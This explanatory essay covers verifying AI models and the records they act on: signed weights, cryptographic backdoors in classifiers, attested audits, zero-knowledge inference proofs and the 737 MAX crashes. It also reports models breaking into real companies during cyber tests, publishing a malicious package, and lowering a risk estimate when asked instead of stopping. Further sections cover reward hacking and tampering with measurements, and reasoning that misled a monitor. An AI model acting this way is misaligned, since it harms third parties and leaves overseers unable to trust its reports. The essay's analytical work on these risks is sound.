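A publisher can sign a model's weights before anyone runs them. NVIDIA does this for every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, using the OpenSSF Model Signing standard. The publisher lists the hash of each file and signs the list, so the signature covers the configuration as well as the weights. Publishers can also use Sigstore, which uses temporary keys and a public log.

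Google (2025) says that Sigstore lets users trust a model, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". That is a large assumption, because signing happens after training and the signature doesn't cover anything that went wrong in the training data or on the training machines. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* goes too far when it says a matching hash confirms that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". A match shows that these are the files somebody signed, but their creators may not know everything that training put into them.

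Comparing hashes can show that a model's weights have changed, but not whether its behaviour has. Suppose a toy dispatcher has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and accepts a load if $a$ times the load's temperature is less than $b$. With $a=1$ and $b=8$, it accepts anything below 8°C. Changing the weights to 2 and 16 changes the hash but none of the decisions. Changing them to 1 and 80 also changes the hash, but the dispatcher now accepts nearly every load.

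Nobody can reliably work out what a model with billions of weights will do by reading them, though anyone could with two. If the weights are secret, users can't even try. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, notes that the verifier of a proprietary program learns only that "something with this digest is running". A user can still compare digests to confirm that today's model is the same as yesterday's.

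### Undetectable backdoors

A suspicious customer who has the weights might hire an expert to search them for hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some models no efficient search can succeed, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company secretly sells applicants a tiny change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval. A dishonest trainer of the depot's model could sell hauliers a similar change to the hundredths of a degree in their temperature logs.

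The definition concerns classifiers that answer yes or no, written as +1 or −1. A backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ comes with a secret key. Whoever holds the key can turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer ($\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$). The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm running in reasonable (polynomial) time can distinguish $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier.

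The first theorem applies to any training procedure, but it only shows that the backdoor is hidden from people who can query the model without seeing inside it. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is also the minimum assumption that digital signatures require. The trainer adds a check to the model that treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. An expert with the weights might notice the check but couldn't trigger it.

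In the second theorem, the expert may see all the weights and training data and still can't detect the backdoor. It assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard, as much post-quantum cryptography does, and it covers a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer trained by a method called Random Fourier Features. Such a network computes

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big),$$

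where the trainer is supposed to draw each vector $g_i$ at random. A dishonest trainer instead draws vectors that look random but share a secret. For a hidden vector $k$, every $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to the input therefore moves every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign, and the model's answer reverses too. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one-hidden-layer networks of another common type (ReLU networks), based on a different hardness assumption.

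In this second construction, the trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so attesting the program and the data would not rule out a backdoor. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers or get proof that they were fair. Even that wouldn't help a customer who relies on the trainer to choose the training method.

Later work has both strengthened and limited these results. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, in the lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as those made with the key. The paper's own construction covers deep networks, and even a detector with unlimited computing power gains at most a small, known advantage over guessing. The construction requires a first layer of fixed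 random numbers that compresses the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers in a limited range. It also produces a different kind of backdoor, which lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. The paper also describes an extension of the 2022 results to language models, but this depends on a form of program obfuscation that is far from practical, and even the honest models have to contain obfuscated circuits.

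The most reassuring reply for language models is *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), which covers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attacker labels the examples by a secret rule, which the model has to learn from them. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor doesn't work. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

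Kaneko's proof assumes the defender has examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, which the weights alone don't provide. It doesn't apply to a trainer who edits the weights directly or manipulates the random numbers, so it offers little assurance to a customer who distrusts the model's maker.

It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that should add numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random $u$ and has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, then add the two results. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, so after many repetitions with new values of $u$, the most common answer is almost certainly correct. An attacker can corrupt the answer to one chosen question but not the answers to most random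 ones. The paper proves that related methods work for models when the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a linear or polynomial function. Nobody has shown that judgements about ordinary text follow such a pattern.

### Attested tests

If inspecting the weights isn't enough, the vaccine maker can test the model. The model's developer may not want to hand over the weights, and the tester may not want to reveal the questions, in case the developer trains on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a system in which both sides send these, encrypted, to a TEE that neither controls. The TEE runs the test, and its attestation ties hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the score. A transparency log publishes the result. Later, another TEE loads the model for users and stops if the weights' hash doesn't match the one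 from the test. Each answer then comes with an attestation that links the model, the user's prompt, the answer and the score.

The design protects against attackers who control the network and people with administrator or physical access to the server, but everyone has to trust the maker of the TEE, which was Amazon Web Services in the prototype. Later physical attacks on other TEEs, such as TEE.fail, make the protection against people with access to the server harder to rely on in general.

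Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The enclave had no graphics processor and produced 1.84 tokens (words or word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on a graphics processor. The paper reports 21.7 times, but by its own prices that figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave. The more recent benchmarks of protected graphics processors suggest that most of the enclave's cost came from the older hardware.

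To fit the model into the enclave, the team also had to quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. The quantised model answered 51.4% of the questions on a general-knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the fuller version, though other settings differed too. The TEE can attest that the quantised model was made from the fuller version, but not that the two behave alike.

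*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to a language model that helps a public agency score grant proposals. The agency keeps the scoring guide secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model, but rejected applicants need some assurance that the agency followed its own rules.

The agency publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring guide and prompt. When a proposal arrives, software hashes the file, removes hidden text and hashes the cleaned version. A TEE then scores the cleaned proposal and signs a bundle containing both hashes, the measurements, the time and the scores. The attestation report authenticates the signing key, which exists only for that session. Human reviewers make the final decision.

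Bicakci considers six threats: applicants who game the scoring, hidden instructions to the model inside a proposal, altered scores, the wrong model or guide, an altered proposal, and a snooping server operator. Software cleans the proposal outside the TEE, so the TEE can't attest that the applicant's best argument wasn't removed. To check, an auditor has to repeat the cleaning on the original file and compare hashes. Bicakci proposes a design but doesn't measure its speed or cost, and cautions that attestation "does not prove that an evaluation is fair or scientifically correct".

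### From a test score to behaviour in use

People who rely on a published test score usually assume that the tester ran the test as described, that the tested model is the one now in use, and that the score predicts how the model will behave.

Attestation is well suited to checking the first assumption. The hashes in the report show which questions and scoring program produced the result. But a developer can run many attested tests and publish only the good results, so Imamura advises users to specify in advance which tests they require. Imamura also suggests having a neutral party host the TEE, because a developer with physical access to it might be able to forge the report.

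The second assumption, that the model in production is the one that was tested, often goes unchecked. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* warns that a provider can have one model audited and deploy another. Users can rule this out by comparing the weight hash from the test with the hash attached to each answer. They also need to compare the serving code and standing instructions, since the same weights can behave very differently under other instructions. These checks work only for answers that come with an attestation.

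The third assumption concerns inputs the model hasn't received yet, so attestation can't support it. Statistics can help if the test questions are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. If the model answers 500 such questions without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% would still mean 6,000 mistakes in a million decisions.

Even this limit fails if the inputs in use differ from those in the test, and people who want to exploit the model will look for inputs that differ. A random test has almost no chance of including a secret backdoor trigger. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations, whose scores would be misleading even if recorded faithfully. The depot's dispatcher would get better evidence from later checks of whether the accepted vaccine was good.

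### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Attested inference requires trusting the company that made the chip, and a cryptographic proof removes that requirement. The server commits to its weights, runs the model and attaches a proof that the committed weights produce this output from this input. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

The difficulty is to make checking cheaper than repeating the work. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which comes down to adding up many products. Many proof systems check such sums with a method called sumcheck. As a small example, let

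$$g(a,b) = 1 + 2a + 3b + 4ab,$$

and suppose the server claims that the four values with $a$ and $b$ equal to 0 or 1 add up to 18.

1. The server adds the cases $b=0$ and $b=1$ and sends the result as a formula in $a$, which is $5+8a$. The user checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 13, add up to 18.
2. The user picks a random number, say $a=7$, where the formula gives 61. The server now sends $g(7,b) = 15+31b$. The user checks that 15 and 46 add up to 61.
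3. The user picks another random number, say $b=4$, where this formula gives 139. The user calculates $g(7,4)$ directly and also gets 139.

A server that falsely claimed a total of 19 would have to send a wrong formula in the first step, such as $5+9a$. The wrong and correct formulas are different straight lines, which meet in at most one point, so they almost always give different values at a randomly chosen $a$. The server then has to send another wrong formula to hide the difference. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. At the end, the user needs only one value of $g$, which the server supplies by opening its commitment. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime and use lookup tables for steps that aren't sums of products.

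These proofs have rapidly become faster to generate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects reported figures, starting with zkLLM, an earlier system. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a newer one and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. Each figure in the table is for a single graphics processor, but the processors and the statements proved differ, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

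| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 44 | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion weights, 16 billion used per token | 111 | Yes |

In April 2026, Bicakci called such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of weights. By November, Sable could prove a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, while a TEE adds very little time.

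A provider could reduce the computing time by proving only a random sample of its answers, chosen after it has committed to all of them. Proving 1% would add 41 to 50% to the computing time. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of those answers.

Each system also has gaps. Ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can change with the order of the calculations, so Sable proves an exact whole-number version of the model. In one test, this version's top-ranked next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proof doesn't apply to the original, so a customer has to use and test the whole-number version. Sable's proofs also leak information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal secret weights. By default, FlashProve proves only one token of a reply,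 and a reply the server has cut short passes as a complete, shorter one. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices, which it derives from a number the user supplies.

Proofs can also replace attestation for some tests. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a committed model scores on inputs an auditor chooses. For a 512-token input, proving time ranged from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion.

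The proof still takes its input as given. If the truck's log falsely records 5°C, the server can prove that the approved model accepts a load at 5°C, but not that the load was at that temperature.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Some researchers want to use similar tools to verify agreements between countries. If governments agreed to limit the training of powerful AI systems, each could declare its data centres, and the chips there could attest to what they were running. Inspectors could then check that no declared chip was used in a forbidden training run.

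They would learn nothing about undeclared chips. As with the AI agent's unlogged email, a country that has hidden 20,000 chips in a warehouse can send the same truthful reports as one that has hidden none. Location checks don't help either, because a hidden chip can be kept from responding to them.

The evidence has to come from outside the reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden data centres with satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, and then inspecting suspicious sites. Suppliers' records could also reveal a hidden data centre, because it needs many specialised parts besides chips. Inspectors could check for hidden rooms by comparing a building's plans with the building itself, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

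Inspectors can also check electricity use. If the attested work at a site should take 20 megawatts and the site draws 26, they can ask what is using the other six. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this check fails if other computing that uses a lot of power shares the building. It proposes keeping AI chips in their own data centres, away from sensitive military sites where governments would be reluctant to admit inspectors.

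A country could avoid conspicuous buildings by spreading its chips over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects whistleblowers and chain-of-custody records, which track each chip from the factory onwards, to remain useful in that case. If the records show that manufacturers delivered 100,000 chips to the country and its declared sites account for 93,000, the government has to explain the other 7,000. Some may be broken or in storage, and inspectors can ask to see them. The count will miss any smuggled or secretly made chips.

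## What happens when an autonomous system acts on an intact but false record?

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after their flight-control software acted on false sensor readings. The accidents killed 346 people. The software ran as Boeing had designed it, and nobody had tampered with the data.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The software function involved was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward, which would make the control column feel lighter near a stall than US regulations allow. MCAS corrects for this when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high, by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft has a sensor for this angle on each side, but the original MCAS relied on only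 one.

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, describes the first crash, of Lion Air Flight 610. Mechanics replaced the left sensor on October 28, 2018, and the replacement read 21 degrees too high. The installation test should have revealed the error, but the investigators couldn't establish that anyone had performed it properly. At one point on the fatal flight the next morning, the flight recorder logged 18 degrees from the left sensor and −3 from the right.

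MCAS activated at least 17 times in just over four minutes, and each time the pilots used their trim switches to bring the nose back up. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the sensor still gave a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees from its current position, so several commands could together move it further than the pilots could counter with the control column alone.

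The software's hash would have matched Boeing's reference value, because the aircraft was running the approved program. Signing the sensor data wouldn't have helped. The computers that pass on the angle label it "valid" unless they detect an electrical fault, and a badly calibrated sensor or a bent vane doesn't cause one. The FAA calls the result "valid erroneous" data.

People had a chance to find the fault the night before the crash. The crew of the previous flight had the same false reading, used the cutout switches to turn off the electric stabiliser trim, and landed safely. They reported some malfunctions, but not their use of the switches or the active stall warning. The aircraft also had no working alert for disagreement between the two sensors. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge.

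The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, was in March 2019. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), as quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, names repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, "due to erroneous AOA input", as the most probable cause. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, agrees that false values triggered MCAS. But it found that the sensor had lost its vane after hitting something, most likely a bird, and complained that the Ethiopian report left this evidence out. It also wanted the crew's handling of the emergency to count as a cause. Neither agency's explanation involves altered software or data.

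Boeing's redesign compares the readings from the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS and a related function called Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. On the Lion Air flight, the readings differed by nearly four times that limit. If the sensors agree, the software takes the middle value of the two current readings and its own previous result, which reduces the effect of a reading that swings back and forth.

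The comparison can't show which sensor is wrong, and two sensors stuck at the same wrong angle would pass it, as two frozen ones did on the Lufthansa Airbus. MCAS can still run on one sensor if the computers detect an electrical fault in the other. The redesign therefore limits what MCAS can do with a false reading. MCAS can push the nose down only once for each period of high angle of attack. A separate limit keeps it from moving the stabiliser too far for the pilots to hold the aircraft level with the column.

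### A test that was not sealed

A false record can also be a written description of a system's surroundings. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

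In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional company's, and copied and changed its users' data.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models do not behave as intended. It argued that the models had some reason to think the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which found that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also said that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what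 they wrote.

The false description does excuse some of the confusion. Designers make these tests realistic on purpose, so one convincing website proves little. But evidence accumulates. Suppose a model is 99% sure at first that everything it can reach is simulated, and then makes five independent observations, each four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the internet is real become

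$$\frac{1}{99} \times 4^5 \approx 10.3,$$

or about 10 to 1. Observations in a good simulation aren't fully independent, because a designer who imitates one website will probably imitate others, so a careful model might need more of them. It would still have to count them.

When Anthropic showed each result from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence this way in about 1% of its steps.

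Signs that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Anthropic added these signs and restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before. One line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route, but in 22% of those reruns it then searched for a simulated way to do the same thing.

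Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. Adding a record that showed the business was years old only reduced the share of reruns in which the model acted against the company from 69% to about 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 needed instructions specifying what it was allowed to attack, and it had none, so a true statement about the internet might not have stopped it.

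Signing the description would have shown only that the instructions came from Anthropic and that nobody had changed them, both of which were already true. The description was false because Anthropic and the company that built the tests had misunderstood each other about internet access. In BAN logic, the jurisdiction assumption failed, since Anthropic could decide what the model was allowed to do but was wrong about whether a network connection was open.

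Remote attestation of the test machines might have missed the problem for the same reason. The machines would have passed if the people who chose the reference values thought the open configuration was correct. A more direct check would have been to try connecting to the internet from every machine in the test. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify a test's isolation before every evaluation, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

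It also recommends that they write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open, which would make the claim about access false. A signature is also more useful on an instruction than on a claim, because the recipient of an instruction mainly needs to know that it came from someone entitled to give it.

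### Systems that can change what is measured

The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was already wrong when MCAS used it. An autonomous system can also make a measurement misleading through its own actions. Suppose the vaccine truck's AI controls the air vents, and its developers train it to save fuel while keeping the logged temperature at 5°C. It could learn to aim the cold air at the probe and let the cargo warm up. The thermometer would sign every reading correctly, and nobody would have intended fraud.

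Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explored this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating locks and other machinery too complicated for people to follow. For each possible plan, it predicts what the vault's camera would show, and people choose a plan whose predicted video shows the diamond still in place. But some plans let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the predicted video looks the same as if the diamond were still there.

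Signing the camera's data doesn't solve this, because the camera would sign a genuine recording of the picture, just as a C2PA camera signs a photograph of a screen. More cameras would make the deception harder, but a more capable AI could find plans that fool them all.

The AI may nevertheless have predicted the theft to work out what the camera would show, so Christiano and colleagues ask how to train it to report what it knows. The obvious method, rewarding correct answers about whether the diamond is safe in cases where people know the answer, can produce either a system that reports the truth or one that predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

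| What happens | What the camera shows | Truthful answer | Answer a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it | An empty stand | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | A diamond | Stolen | Safe |

The two systems give the same answers in the first two cases, so training on those can't separate them. If the third case gets into the training data with a label based on the video, training rewards the wrong system. Christiano and colleagues looked for a method that would work even in the worst case and didn't find one. Training might still produce a truthful system in practice, but the system's answers on the training examples wouldn't show that it was truthful.

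In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Fabien Roger and colleagues tested this problem on four collections of short texts, one of them based on the diamond. Each text came with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. In some examples, every measurement was positive because the outcome had occurred, and in others because of tampering. A detection method had to tell these apart using a language model that could predict the measurements and a small set of trusted examples without tampering. The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the collections but fell short of the highest achievable scores. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so the experiment did not test whether models would tamper on their own.

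METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks. When asked to write a faster program in one of these tasks, o3 interfered with the step that made the timing accurate. It cheated in fewer than 1% of runs on another set of tasks. METR thought the difference might be partly because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the first set.

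In 2026, Anthropic investigated what happens when training rewards this behaviour. It deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks with flaws it could exploit for a high score. In later simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, the program that scores it during training. In a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had made on the AI company Hugging Face, a model trained this way attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the Claude models in regular use did.

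A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor too. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a monitor caught more cheating on coding tasks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. In the Mythos 5 incident, reading the reasoning made detection worse. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed, because the model had kept writing that everything was simulated. The transcript accurately preserved that claim, but the claim was false. A monitor should therefore judge the actions on their own as well as with the model's explanation.

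### How quickly a record goes out of date

A record can also be true when someone signs it and false by the time a system acts on it. Suppose conditions in the truck change at random, on average $\lambda$ times an hour. Divide a period of $t$ hours into $n$ very short intervals. The chance of a change in any one of them is about $\lambda t/n$, so the chance that nothing changes in the whole period is

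$$\left(1 - \frac{\lambda t}{n}\right)^n \to e^{-\lambda t}$$

as $n$ grows. The chance that a record of age $t$ is out of date is therefore $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. If conditions change once an hour on average, a record 10 minutes old is out of date with probability $1 - e^{-1/6}$, or about 15%.

| Age of the record | Chance that conditions have changed |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 1% |
| 3 minutes | 5% |
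| 10 minutes | 15% |
| 30 minutes | 39% |
| 1 hour | 63% |

To keep the chance below a limit $\varepsilon$, the system has to reject records older than $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)/\lambda$. Records can be up to about three minutes old with a 5% limit, and about 36 seconds old with a 1% limit. Reducing the risk from 5% to 1% therefore takes about five times as many readings, each of which uses battery power and network capacity.

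The formula is a rough guide, because real changes aren't evenly random. A delivery driver opens the door at every stop, so a reading taken just before a stop goes out of date much faster than one taken on the motorway. The formula also doesn't apply when someone can choose when to make the change. A thief who knows the thermometer takes a reading on the hour can open the door at one minute past.

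### Rules for systems that act without a person

These cases suggest some rules for designers, though none of the rules works in every case.

A signed claim should state what somebody checked, how and when. On the 737 MAX, the label "no electrical fault detected" would have been more accurate than "valid", and might have led an engineer to ask what would happen if the vane was bent. In the Claude tests, the instructions could have listed which machines someone had tested for internet access. An empty list would have been a warning. This requires little more than longer messages and some extra work for whoever writes them, but it mainly helps people who want to avoid mistakes. In the vault, an exact statement that the camera recorded light reaching its lens would still be true if the light came from the picture.

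Before doing something it can't undo, a system should get evidence from a second source that doesn't share the first source's faults. The Lion Air aircraft already had such a source in its right-hand sensor. Designers also have to consider small actions together, because the pilots could reverse each MCAS command but not the combined effect of several. In the Claude tests, the models could have asked the organisers whether a newly found company was part of the exercise, if anyone had been available to answer. The vault needs evidence that the AI can't influence, such as the result of a guard going in and testing the diamond.

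How much evidence to demand depends on what a mistake would cost. If a correct action gains $G$ and a wrong one loses $L$, acting is worthwhile on average only if the chance $p$ of being wrong satisfies

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If breaking into a real company is 1,000 times as bad as finishing the exercise is good, a system should continue only if the chance that its target is real is below about 0.1%. In one rerun, Anthropic interrupted Mythos 5 and asked for that chance, and the model answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1 to 2% or less instead of stopping. Even 1% is ten times that 0.1% limit.

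Demanding more evidence also delays good decisions. In the earlier example, 5% of loads are warm and someone chills the probe in half of those. Of 1,000 loads, the dispatcher would accept about 931 cold ones and 25 warm ones. Suppose the depot adds a chemical label that changes colour in 98% of warm loads and, by mistake, in 2% of cold ones. If nobody interferes with the labels, the dispatcher will accept about half a warm load per 1,000 instead of 25, but it will hold back about 19 more cold loads. That seems worthwhile for vaccine. If nobody were chilling the probes, the label would hold back the same 19 cold loads to catch about one warm one, and the depot might prefer to inspect a random sample.

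Every record should also have an age limit. This wouldn't have saved either aircraft, because their false readings were new, and it wouldn't have helped with the claim about internet access, which was false from the start. But it might have prevented another of the Claude incidents. An internal research model was working on its assigned target when the test environment automatically shut the target down at its 24-hour limit. The model searched for the target on the internet and broke into another company's system. If the instructions had expired with the target, the run would have ended then.

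Instructions can lose their effect long before they expire. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a reminder to interact only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Having a separate program check each action against the permitted list would be safer than relying on the reminder, but it slows every action down, and somebody has to keep the list up to date.

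When sources conflict or the task has become impossible, the system needs a safe fallback. MCAS can switch itself off because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The Claude models had no working fallback in the tests. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried seven more times and later broke into an outside system. When Anthropic reran the research model's incident with a way to end the task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

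Switching off isn't always safe, however. Boeing's update also makes the autopilot disconnect in some situations when the aircraft flies too slowly, but not when both autopilot channels are in use. The FAA says this exception exists partly because the autopilot has to stay available in poor visibility. In the vault, a successful deception doesn't trigger the safe action, because every camera shows a diamond and no readings conflict.

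False alarms can make a fallback unpopular. Boeing chose the 5.5-degree limit to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. A lower limit would detect smaller errors but needlessly switch MCAS off more often. During test flights of the new software, a warning light came on because the two flight-control computers had slightly different input data, and Boeing had to revise the program.

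Anthropic faced a similar choice when it trained Mythos 5. It had developed impossible training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that they couldn't be completed. There was weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found a version trained without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that version. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. It no longer thinks the tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness, and it believes removing them probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

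A reasonable fallback for the vaccine dispatcher is to put a doubtful load in the depot's own refrigerator, marked "do not use", until a pharmacist has examined it. This avoids sending out bad vaccine without throwing away good doses. But someone could then delay a delivery just by making one thermometer disagree with another, so the depot needs enough staff to examine the loads it holds before patients miss their appointments.
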